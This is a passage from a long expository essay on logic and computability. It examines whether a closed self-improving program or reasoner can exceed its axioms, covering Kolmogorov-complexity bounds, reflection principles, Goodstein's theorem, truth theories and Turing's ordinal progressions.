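One could also read a different limit on reasoning into Chaitin's theorem. Even if heavy theorems are derivable, the smallest L that works for a theory might measure how powerful the theory is. A system would then need axioms with more bits to prove more.

Michiel van Lambalgen had already questioned this in 1989. According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and ZF (set theory without the axiom of choice) share the same smallest L, and that nobody knew whether ZF had a higher L than PA. Raatikainen goes further and argues that L depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of how to code programs. He puts all programs in a numbered list and defines the complexity of a number as the position of the first program that prints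 it. He can then give L almost any value by changing the list.

To make the constant zero, he puts at position 0 a program that searches for a proof that some number has a complexity greater than 0, and prints the number if it finds one. If the theory had such a proof, program 0 would print the number, whose complexity would then be 0, so a sound theory has no such proof. If the program searches the proofs of ZFC, the same list makes the constant zero for every sound theory from Q to ZFC. To make the constant enormous, he puts at position 1 a program that prints the theory's axioms, followed by an enormous number of programs that obviously do nothing, and then the first program that prints the number 1. The theory can then prove that the number 1 has an enormous complexity, although its axioms have a complexity of only 1.

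Raatikainen concedes that these lists are bizarre. In an ordinary programming language, Chaitin's proof still caps the smallest L at the length of the proof checker plus a constant. But Raatikainen has a further argument that does not depend on a strange list. The first program that never prints anything, but that the theory cannot prove silent, determines the smallest L. As long as the theory cannot rule out that this program prints w, it cannot prove that w has a higher complexity.

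One can therefore raise the constant without making a theory much stronger. Second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Its constant is determined by finitely many facts it proves, each of which is that some particular program never prints anything. Adding these facts to Q as axioms gives Q a constant at least as high as that of second-order arithmetic. Adding the next true fact of the same kind raises it further, yet the enlarged Q can still prove hardly any mathematics.

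Chaitin's own conclusion in 1982, unlike the argument against self-improvement, was that mathematicians should be readier to adopt new axioms, as physicists do, when the axioms are useful and supported by plenty of evidence. He also credited the computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz with making him realise that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic.

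### How many bits a self-revising program can gain

The argument can also be applied to programs instead of theorems. In June 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked, in *Is there a model for RSI?*, for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents must work out how to improve without outside information. The bound associated with him is that such a program gains at most about log n bits of complexity after n revisions.

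The derivation is short. Let P₀ be the initial program and Pₙ the version after n revisions. The system is closed and deterministic, so another program can print Pₙ by containing P₀, simulating it through exactly n revisions and printing the code that results. This takes K(P₀) bits for the initial program, a constant c for the simulator, and about log₂ n bits to write down n. So

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + c,

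leaving out a smaller term for marking where n ends. A million revisions can add only about 20 bits beyond the constant. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ revisions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, can add only about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text.

A machine can produce descendants more complex than itself even when nothing comes in from outside. Peter de Blanc gave an example on the same mailing list, and McCabe (2008) quoted it in a reply. A machine copies itself, increasing a model number by one each time. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the original. The extra bits only specify which descendant we mean. If a program itself determines when to stop and prints the final version, the log n term vanishes.

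The bound is correct, but it does not limit the later versions in the way the argument requires. The program that switches from Q to ZFC already contains ZFC, so the switch adds no information. Its second version proves far more than the first, yet it could be simpler, because it can delete Q and the instruction to switch. Raatikainen points out that something similar holds between theories that logicians use. The axioms of ZFC appear to be simpler to write down than those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker theory without infinite sets.

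### The argument from a shortest program

In 2023 a Twitter user called atroyn gave a version that avoids theorems and defines intelligence as the ability to predict. It went roughly as follows. Let p₁ be the shortest program that predicts the world to some standard. A more intelligent program p₂ would need more bits. But if p₁ writes p₂ without outside help, then p₁ is a description of p₂, so p₂ cannot have a higher complexity. Therefore p₁ cannot write a more intelligent program.

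*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the successor has no more complexity than its predecessor but denies that this makes it worse. An ideal reasoner could be quite simple, with a starting assignment of probabilities, a rule for updating them and some method of approximation. A bad reasoner may take far more bits to describe, because the description has to include all the ways it goes wrong. For example, a program that predicts a ball's path from a table of a hundred measurements can be longer but less accurate than one that uses the formula for a parabola.

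Assuming that p₁ is the shortest program that meets its standard strengthens the argument, but not enough. Any better predictor also meets that standard, so it must be at least as long as p₁. Since p₁ can write p₂, the complexity of p₂ is also at most that of p₁ plus a constant. These two bounds conflict only if every improvement needs more bits than the constant allows, and the argument doesn't show that. The first self-improving program is also unlikely to be the shortest that meets its standard, since people will have written it. A program with wasted bits can improve by replacing them with something useful. It can also improve by running faster, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

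### More bits and more ability

Yudkowsky's essay addresses a stronger connection between complexity and ability. A solver that correctly determines, for every program of up to N bits, whether that program will halt must itself have a complexity of nearly N. Another program could use the solver to find all the programs of up to N bits that halt, run them, and print the first string that none of them printed. That string has a complexity greater than N. But the program that found it consists of only the solver, a few instructions and the number N, so the solver must supply almost all of the N bits.

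Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that a system can solve more problems by increasing its complexity. The theorem shows that a certain ability requires many bits, not that having many bits brings the ability. He points out that adding random bits would also raise a system's complexity.

An example from Chaitin's 1982 paper makes the difference precise. Let h be the number of programs shorter than N bits that eventually halt. Writing h down takes N bits, and no description of it is shorter by more than a constant. Someone who knows h can run all these programs in parallel until h of them have halted, and then conclude that the rest never will. Adding the true value of h to PA as an axiom therefore settles whether each of these programs halts, although running them would take impractically long. Adding the results of N coin tosses, which have about the same complexity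 as h, would settle none of these questions.

The bound on the solver is also only an upper limit on what a program of a given size can do. Yudkowsky measures size by a Turing machine's number of internal states. The theorem may allow a machine with 500 states to solve the halting problem for machines with nearly 500 states, but he would be astonished if any 500-state machine could solve it for all machines with up to 50. So a closed system that has reached its maximum complexity may still be very far from the greatest ability that this complexity permits.

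He illustrates how much this still allows with an imaginary 400-bit program. Given unlimited memory and time, it simulates a universe in which life evolves, invents science and builds a civilisation larger than anything in our universe. By Kolmogorov's measure, the civilisation's whole history still contains only about 400 bits. The civilisation would nevertheless be far better at mathematics than any person, even though specifying a single human brain takes many more bits.

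Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. Some 400-bit programs would be beyond even this civilisation, because they can produce things as intricate as the civilisation itself. His example of a problem it couldn't solve is finding the Busy Beaver number for 100 states, which is the longest a Turing machine with 100 states can run before halting. He expects this to be out of reach for any self-improving mind without sensory input, if the laws of physics are as we believe. Such a limit still leaves room for enormous improvement.

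### Predicting every sequence up to a given complexity

The best remaining version of the argument comes from a theorem in Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considers programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each bit before reading it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it bit by bit.

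Legg proves that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity greater than n minus a constant. For any predictor p, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what p predicts. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping its answer, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p), the complexity of p, plus a constant. If p takes 5,000 bits and the flipping instructions take 200, then p is wrong about every bit of a sequence of complexity 5,200 or less, so it cannot learn all sequences up to that complexity.

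Self-improvement does not remove this limit. If a predictor rewrites its own code whenever it makes a mistake, the whole procedure is still one program, so there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what that program predicts. This sequence is hardly more complex than the system's starting code. The system gets every prediction wrong, even though it is given every earlier bit and may revise itself after each one.

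So at least one ability does require bits, and a closed system cannot give itself more than a fixed level of it. Mahoney cites Legg's paper in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, where he discusses how small such a system could be. He suggests that the minimum might be the complexity of the underlying hardware or programming language, plus that of some model of the environment.

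However, Legg's theorem concerns the ability to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences designed to defeat the predictor. A predictor that lacks this ability can still learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that begins with a finite string and then continues with 0s forever. If the string consists of a billion coin tosses, the sequence has a complexity of about a billion bits. A system could start with this predictor and, without outside information about how to improve, switch to one that also recognises repeating patterns. It would then learn infinitely many sequences that it would previously have got wrong. Legg's theorem rules out a closed system that learns everything up to an ever higher level of complexity, but not one that comes to learn far more than it did at the start.

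## What a system gains by adding its own soundness as an axiom

A program that starts with Robinson arithmetic (Q) and switches to ZFC can prove more than its initial theory does, but only because a programmer put ZFC into its code. A better objection to the claim that a reasoner cannot exceed its axioms uses an axiom that the system can write down for itself. Suppose a system reasons from Peano arithmetic (PA) and accepts whatever PA proves. It can mechanically construct Con(PA), the sentence that PA is consistent, from a description of PA's axioms. Since it already accepts PA's theorems, it would seem to have good reason to accept this sentence too. But PA does not prove Con(PA), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so adding Con(PA) as an axiom lets the system prove more than PA does. The enlarged theory also proves PA's Gödel sentence, which Con(PA) implies.

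How much the system gains depends on which formulation of PA's soundness it adds as an axiom. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting PA justifies adding such an axiom.

### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

A theory T in the language of arithmetic cannot take "everything T proves is true" as a single axiom, because that language cannot express it. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, since the diagonal lemma would turn such a formula into a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Logicians use three substitutes, listed here from weakest to strongest. Prov(⌜φ⌝) is the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves φ, and ∀x means "for every number x".

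- **Consistency**, Con(T), is the single sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝).
- **Local reflection** is the axiom Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ.
- **Uniform reflection** is the axiom ∀x (Prov(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)) for every formula φ(x). The dot means that the numeral for x goes into φ before T's proof begins.

Local reflection implies consistency. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since 0 is not 1, T does not prove it. Local reflection is also stronger than consistency. If φ is ¬Con(T), the axiom is "if T proves ¬Con(T), then ¬Con(T)". Since local reflection already implies Con(T), T does not prove ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

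Uniform reflection includes local reflection as the case where φ has no variable, and Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that it is properly stronger. The difference shows when T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each by a separate proof. Local reflection leads from "T proves φ(7)" to φ(7), one number at a time, while uniform reflection leads from "for every n, T proves φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)".

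### Goodstein's theorem

Goodstein's theorem, which PA does not prove, shows why this difference matters. The theorem contains nothing about proofs or code numbers, and *A walk with Goodstein* (Fernández-Duque and Weiermann, 2020) calls it arguably the first purely number-theoretic statement known to be independent of PA.

To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and carry on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins as follows:

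- 4 = 2². Replacing 2 with 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26.
- 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing 3 with 4 gives 42, and subtracting 1 leaves 41.
- 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1. Replacing 4 with 5 gives 61, and subtracting 1 leaves 60.

This sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that such a sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

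*Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives the full proof, which replaces the base with the infinite ordinal ω. Then 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, since ω replaces any base, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. All these ordinals are below ε₀.

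PA proves each individual case, because the sequence from any given starting number is a finite calculation, and a record of that calculation can serve as a proof. The record takes a few lines for 3 and would not fit in the observable universe for 4, but PA has a much shorter proof for 4 that uses ordinals.

### Why PA does not prove the general statement

One explanation comes from how fast the sequences' lengths grow. A function is provably total in PA if PA proves that some program for it gives an output for every input. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, describes how to measure such functions with the Hardy hierarchy, which assigns a function H_α to each ordinal α up to ε₀:

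- H₀(n) = n.
- H_{α+1}(n) = H_α(n + 1).
- If α has no immediate predecessor, H_α(n) = H_{α[n]}(n), where α[n] is the nth member of a standard sequence of ordinals that climbs towards α.

For example, H_ω(n) is 2n and H_{ω²}(n) is n·2ⁿ, so for n = 10 they give 20 and 10,240. Stanley Wainer showed that every function provably total in PA is eventually bounded by H_α for some α below ε₀. H_{ε₀} outgrows every H_α with α below ε₀. E. A. Cichon showed in 1983 that the length of a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting number, does too. PA therefore cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends.

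Gentzen's consistency proof gives another explanation. Rathjen reports that Goodstein originally called his paper "A note on Gentzen's theorem" and claimed in it that PA could not prove the result. Goodstein removed the claim after the referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that his version covered sequences with arbitrary jumps in the base, which the language of PA cannot express. Rathjen shows that Goodstein could have kept the claim for a restricted version, in which the bases come from a simple kind of program. Over PA, this version is equivalent to the statement that no such program produces an endless descent below ε₀. Gentzen had derived Con(PA) from that statement, so if PA proved the restricted version, it would also prove its own consistency.

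### Why consistency is too weak and uniform reflection is enough

Adding Con(PA) to PA does not yield Goodstein's theorem. If it did, PA alone would prove that for every m, there is a number k such that either the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0 at step k, or k is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. (If PA is consistent, the theorem gives such a k, and if PA is inconsistent, the code of a proof of 0 = 1 is such a k.) A program could then search for the smallest such k, and PA would prove that the search always ends. Since PA is in fact consistent, the search would always return the length of the Goodstein sequence. This length would then be a provably total function of PA, which contradicts the fact that it is not one.

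The same argument covers every true sentence of the form "every number has property P", provided a calculation can check whether any given number has P. Con(PA) has this form because it is the statement that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019), a thesis in mathematical logic, states that PA does not prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a statement about finite combinations, even with all true sentences of this form as extra axioms.

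Local reflection fails for the same reason. Each of its axioms has the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA proves φ, it also proves the axiom. If it does not, then "no number is the code of a proof of φ" is a true sentence of the form just described, and it implies the axiom. Local reflection for PA therefore adds nothing beyond what these true sentences would add, and they do not yield Goodstein's theorem. Local reflection can still yield other mathematics. Cheng describes a scheme about finite binary trees that is equivalent, over PA, to a restricted form of local reflection and adds no provably total functions.

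Uniform reflection does yield Goodstein's theorem, in two steps:

1. PA proves that for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0.
2. By uniform reflection, for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0.

We justify the first step with ordinals, because calling each case a finite calculation would assume that the calculation ends. The sequence from m starts at an ordinal below some finite tower of ωs, whose height depends on m. PA proves the induction principle needed for each tower, and the proofs for taller towers follow a pattern that PA can describe. So PA can prove that a suitable proof exists for every m. It has no single proof that covers every height at once, and uniform reflection makes up for that.

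According to Cheng, Goodstein's theorem is equivalent over PA to only part of the uniform reflection scheme, the part covering sentences that assert the existence of a number with some property that a calculation can check. Dmytro Taranovsky (2006) states the same equivalence over primitive recursive arithmetic, a weaker theory than PA, in *Goodstein's Theorem and Pi^1_1 comprehension*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. A system that adopted Goodstein's theorem as an axiom would therefore gain a statement of PA's soundness for such sentences, even if nobody intended it.

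### From ε₀ to ε₁

The proof-theoretic strength of PA, measured by the induction it proves, is ε₀. In 1968 Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that adding uniform reflection to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀ for every formula.

The enlarged theory can then prove induction well beyond ε₀. Induction up to ε₀ + 1 requires only one more case than induction up to ε₀. If a theory has induction up to α for every formula, a technique of Gentzen's extends it to ω^α. Starting from ε₀ + 1, this gives induction up to ω^{ε₀+1}, which is larger, whereas starting from ε₀ would gain nothing because ω^{ε₀} = ε₀. Repeating the step gives ever taller towers of exponents, whose limit is ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ that satisfies ω^α = α. The new theory proves induction for each ordinal below ε₁ but not for ε₁ itself, so uniform reflection raises the measure from ε₀ to ε₁.

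Adding Con(PA) to PA yields new theorems but leaves the proof-theoretic ordinal at ε₀, so the ordinal does not capture every gain. It mostly tracks induction principles and the fast-growing functions that come with them, which is why it distinguishes uniform reflection from consistency.

The termination of Goodstein's original process is independent of PA, and the termination of some variants is independent of stronger theories. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives a variant whose termination is independent of ID₂, a theory of repeated inductive definitions that is far stronger than PA.

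### Adding a notion of truth

Since arithmetic cannot define its own truth, a system can instead add a new symbol for it. Let Tr(x) mean that x is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic. The compositional axioms, which go back to Tarski, determine the truth of a sentence from its parts:

- An equation between numerals and their sums and products is true if and only if both sides have the same value.
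- The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not.
- "φ and ψ" is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n.

Whether these axioms yield new arithmetic depends on induction. PA's induction scheme covers only properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and Tr is a new symbol. If the scheme stays as it was, the compositional axioms add no theorem of arithmetic to PA. If it is extended to formulas that contain Tr, the system can prove that everything PA proves is true:

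1. PA's axioms are true. The hard cases are its infinitely many induction axioms. For any formula φ, the system applies induction to the property "φ(n) is true". Because this property uses Tr, a single argument covers every φ.
2. PA's rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the length of a proof, every theorem of PA is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA is consistent.

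The same theory, which logicians call CT for "compositional truth", proves uniform reflection for PA and therefore Goodstein's theorem. Its proof-theoretic strength is ε_{ε₀}, the ordinal at position ε₀ in the series ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, so it is much stronger than PA with uniform reflection added once. Taranovsky's post gives a parallel from theories of sets of numbers. ACA₀ allows induction only for sets and proves no arithmetic beyond what PA proves. Allowing induction for every formula gives ACA, which proves Goodstein's theorem.

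Other truth axioms add nothing even with the extended induction. One could adopt, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, the axiom

Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, say those for φ₁ to φₖ. Arithmetic can define truth for a finite list: x is true if x is the code of φ₁ and φ₁ holds, or x is the code of φ₂ and φ₂ holds, and so on. Replacing Tr with this definition turns the proof into an ordinary proof in PA. Łełyk and Nicolai use a version of this argument to show that a theory that also states, one formula at a time, that PA's axioms are true proves no new arithmetic either. A system can thus include statements that each of its axioms is true without proving any new arithmetic, because it can't draw a general conclusion about all proofs.

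Stronger theories apply the truth predicate to sentences that contain it. If all of the equivalences held for these sentences, "this sentence is not true" would lead to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory, FS, keeps the compositional axioms for all sentences but replaces the equivalences with two rules: if φ is a theorem, so is "φ is true", and if "φ is true" is a theorem, so is φ. Volker Halbach showed in 1994 that FS proves the same arithmetic as a hierarchy of truth predicates with all finite levels, where each predicate applies to sentences that use the predicates below it. The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, is based on Saul Kripke's idea that some sentences are neither true nor false. It proves as much arithmetic as a hierarchy that continues through every level below ε₀.

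FS also shows that stronger arithmetic can come with a defective truth predicate. A 1985 result of Vann McGee implies that there is a property such that FS proves that each particular number has it and also that some number lacks it. FS is consistent, and its arithmetical theorems are true, but its truth predicate cannot mean truth if "every number" has its ordinary meaning. Adding uniform reflection to FS produces a contradiction, so a theory may become inconsistent when its own soundness is added as an axiom, even if all its arithmetical theorems are true.

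### Is the addition a conclusion or a new assumption?

Formally, Con(PA) is a new assumption, because PA does not prove it. But a person who accepts PA seems to have accepted Con(PA) already, which is not true of an arbitrary new axiom. Solomon Feferman made this idea precise in a series of papers, asking what someone ought to accept after accepting certain concepts and principles. The philosopher Walter Dean later used the name "implicit commitment thesis" for the resulting view that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to statements the theory does not prove, such as its reflection principles.

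Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh relied on this thesis in *Truth is Simple* (2017). The equivalences Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ imply every single case of the laws for "not" and "and", but they do not imply the general compositional axioms. For any given φ, for example, they imply that the negation of φ is true if and only if φ is not true. Uniform reflection turns these cases into general laws, as it does with Goodstein's theorem. The law for "for every x" needs two rounds of reflection. Proving it for even one formula φ(x) takes the equivalences for φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on together, and a proof can use only finitely many equivalences. The first round supplies them for all numbers at once, which gives the single cases, and the second round generalises over those cases. So the equivalences, which prove no new arithmetic by themselves, lead to a theory that proves a great deal of it, provided that someone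 who accepts them must also accept reflection.

Dean argues in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015) that acceptance does not always bring this commitment. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige someone to accept anything it does not prove. William Tait, for example, identified finitist mathematics, which does not appeal to completed infinite collections, with primitive recursive arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection to that theory yields all of PA, including induction for properties that no calculation can check. A finitist has a principled reason to reject such induction, and therefore the reflection principle. Daniel Isaacson made a similar claim for PA, which he took to contain exactly the arithmetic we can see to be true from our grasp of the natural numbers alone.

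Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza proposed a compromise in 2019. In their view, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to a "semantic core", which includes the truth of its axioms but need not prove any new arithmetical theorems. Any further commitment depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. Tait's finitist can therefore accept primitive recursive arithmetic and nothing stronger, while someone who justifies the same axioms differently might have to accept more.

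Łełyk and Nicolai then derived uniform reflection from two assumptions that look weaker. The first assumption is that a commitment should not depend on how a theory is presented. If a simple procedure converts proofs in one theory into proofs in another, then accepting the second theory commits us to everything that accepting the first does. The second assumption is that if a very weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, then we are committed to "for every x, φ(x)".

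The derivation adds axioms that PA already proves. For each pair of numbers k and n, consider the sentence "if k is the code of a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If k is the code of such a proof, PA proves φ(n), and so proves the sentence. If it isn't, PA can prove that by calculation, and the sentence again follows. Adding all these sentences as axioms therefore changes none of PA's theorems, and by the first assumption it changes none of our commitments. Since every case is now an axiom, the other assumption gives us uniform reflection, the general statement "for all k and n, if k is the code of a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".

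The derivation is valid, but it probably won't persuade Dean's finitist. Łełyk and Nicolai show that neither assumption yields new arithmetic on its own. Together, they let us promote theorems to axioms and then generalise over them, so whenever we can verify that a theory proves every case, we must accept the general statement. That is very close to uniform reflection. A finitist who accepts each case but rejects the generalisation can reject the combination of assumptions for the same reason.

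The strength of the case for reflection depends on the reasons for accepting the theory. Someone who accepts PA because it describes the natural numbers has a reason to believe all of its theorems, and this reason supports reflection as strongly as it supports the axioms. If they accept PA because nobody has found an error in it, they have only inductive evidence for reflection. A program that merely prints PA's theorems has neither reason, and adds reflection because it was programmed to.

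The thesis does not rescue the original argument against self-improvement, because that argument depends on the equation Cn(Cn(T)) = Cn(T), which holds only for deduction. If accepting PA brings commitment to reflection, a defender might say that PA implied reflection all along, but this uses "implied" in a sense broader than deduction. Adding reflection to a sound theory gives a new theory that does not prove its own reflection principle, so another round adds more, though how far such rounds can go is a separate problem. The limit on the whole procedure still applies, since a program that adds reflection principles by a fixed rule is a closed system like any other.

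### Reflection on an unsound theory

A sound theory's reflection principles are true, so adding them produces another sound theory. Adding them to an unsound theory does not correct it.

A consistent system can become inconsistent when it adds its own consistency as an axiom. Let U be PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). U is consistent, but it proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that U, which contains PA, is inconsistent. Adding Con(U) therefore produces a contradiction, even though Con(U) is true, and the resulting system proves every sentence.

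In other cases, an unsound system stays consistent when it adds its own soundness, but it proves new falsehoods. Let V be PA with the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, and assume that ZFC is consistent. V with uniform reflection for V is then also consistent. It proves Goodstein's theorem, which V does not, so it also proves the new falsehood "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and ZFC is inconsistent". The same happens whenever an unsound theory gains a theorem A. If F is a falsehood that the theory already proved, then "A and F" is a new theorem and is false. Adding a system's own soundness as an axiom therefore requires some independent reason to think that the system was sound to begin with.

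### Self-extension in AI designs

Jürgen Schmidhuber compared PowerPlay, one of his AI designs, to this kind of extension. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes it as a framework for training a problem solver on tasks that it invents for itself. PowerPlay repeatedly searches for a new task together with a modification of the solver. It accepts the pair only after demonstrating that the old solver cannot do the task and that the new one can do this task and all the earlier ones. Schmidhuber likens this to Gödel's sequence of theories, in which each theory adds a statement that the one before could not prove.

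Schmidhuber says only that PowerPlay does something similar "in a sense". The qualification matters because many of his example tasks require a particular output within a fixed number of steps, which can be checked by running the solver. A successful run establishes a fact like a single case of Goodstein's theorem, and PA already proves every such fact. PowerPlay can greatly increase what the solver does in practice without adding any claim that the methods used to check it are sound.

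In the preprint *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose a system that goes beyond its axioms. When its search for a proof stalls, the system records the intermediate statements on which the original question depends. It then picks an open statement b and forms two candidate successors, one with b as a new axiom and one with the negation of b. Hegelich and colleagues prove that if the original question is undecidable in the current theory, at least one of these intermediate statements is too. For such a statement, both candidates are consistent, and each settles something that the current theory leaves open. They contrast their system with Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving from its initial axioms that the change is useful.

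This step is riskier than adding a reflection principle. The system cannot tell in general whether b is undecidable or only unproved so far, and if PA proves b, then the candidate with the negation of b is inconsistent. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on later reasoning, consistency checks and evaluation against evidence or the system's purposes to remove bad candidates. But consistency checks cannot remove them all. If b is Goodstein's theorem, then PA with b and PA with the negation of b are both consistent, but only the first is sound. Running examples will not help, because the negation implies only that some sequence never ends, without identifying which one. There is an argument that a reflection principle is true if the current theory is sound, but nothing in the stalled search favours b over its negation.

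The preprint also proves that a fixed, closed architecture cannot keep producing successors that each add irreducible information, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The proof uses the standard bound that n revisions add only about log n bits. But a system can prove new theorems without adding information of this kind. For example, the instruction to add uniform reflection to the current theory is short and never changes, and applying it once to PA gives a theory that proves Goodstein's theorem.

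## How far repeated additions can go

A system that has added its own consistency as an axiom can do the same again, because the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency either. Let T₀ be the initial theory, say PA, and let

- T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

and in general Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). If PA is sound, all of these theories are sound, and each proves something that the one before it does not. There is no last one, but a short program can list all their axioms together: those of PA, then Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on. These axioms form a theory T_ω, the union of the whole series. T_ω is also sound and has axioms that a program can recognise, so by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove Con(T_ω). Adding that sentence gives T_{ω+1}, and the series can continue through T_{ω+2} and T_{ω+ω} to larger ordinals.

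Turing studied series of this kind in 1939. Beyond T_ω, what a stage proves depends on how the ordinal is described. This makes the series a less methodical way to overcome incompleteness than they look, even though every stage supplies an axiom that the previous stage lacked.

### Why the series needs notations

Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the obvious definition does not even determine T_{ω+1}. Con(T_ω) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must refer to T_ω through a program that lists its axioms. Infinitely many programs do this, and T_ω may be unable to prove that two of them list the same axioms. The consistency sentences for those two programs can then differ in strength.

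An ordinal notation settles the choice, because it is a code that includes the program. In Stephen Kleene's system, which logicians call O, the codes are numbers:

- 1 names the ordinal 0.
- If a names α, then 2^a names α + 1.
- If program number e outputs an endless series of notations, each for a larger ordinal and each built up from the one before, then 3·5^e names the first ordinal above them all.

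So 1, 2, 4 and 16 are codes for 0, 1, 2 and 3. If program e outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on, then 3·5^e is a code for ω. A program that outputs only the codes for even numbers gives a different code for ω. Each code a has its own theory T_a. The theory for code 1 is PA, the theory for 2^a is T_a + Con(T_a), and the theory for 3·5^e is the union of the theories for the outputs of e.

No program can decide in general which numbers are genuine notations. Take any program p, and let e be a program that, on input n, runs p for n steps. If p is still running, e outputs the notation for n, and if p has halted, e outputs 0, which is not a notation. Then 3·5^e names ω if p never halts, and names nothing if p halts. A test for genuine notations would therefore solve the halting problem. No program can even list the genuine notations, because the list would eventually include 3·5^e for every p that never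 halts. Since we can identify the programs that do halt by running them, such a list would also solve the halting problem.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing's theorem covers true sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The theorem, as stated in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), is that for each true sentence of this form there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T_a proves the sentence.

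At first this looks like a method for settling Goldbach's conjecture. Walsh explains that the proof instead encodes the truth of the sentence in an unusual description of the theory. With axioms in place of notations, the trick goes as follows:

1. Write a program that lists the axioms of T_ω but also checks 0, 1, 2 and so on for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.
2. If the program finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.
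3. If the conjecture is true, this never happens, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
4. PA proves that if there is a counterexample, the listed theory is inconsistent.
5. Adding the sentence that the listed theory is consistent, which is the step from ω to ω + 1, therefore gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

In Kleene's system, program e outputs notations and cannot output 0 = 1, so the trick must produce an inconsistency another way. Let b = 3·5^e. A program can obtain its own code, so e can compute b. It outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on until it finds a counterexample, then outputs only 2^b, the notation for the stage after b. If there were a counterexample, T_b would include the theory for 2^b and hence the axiom Con(T_b). T_b would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. PA can carry out this argument, and the theory for 2^b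 has Con(T_b) as an axiom, so that theory proves that there is no counterexample.

Nobody learns anything about Goldbach's conjecture this way. The code 2^b names ω + 1 only if the conjecture is true, so we have to know that the conjecture is true before we can know that the code is genuine. The same construction applied to a false sentence produces an inconsistent theory, which proves that sentence too. A proof in such a theory is therefore no evidence until something else shows that the code is genuine. The proof also doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms below ω.

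Turing saw this himself. Walsh quotes him as saying that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value". Turing's example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. The method would prove the theorem if it was true, but only by assuming its truth in the choice of notation.

The theorem does not conflict with the limit on the whole procedure, because it gives each truth its own notation. No single notation works for all truths, since a program can list the axioms of the theory for any one notation.

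### Natural notations

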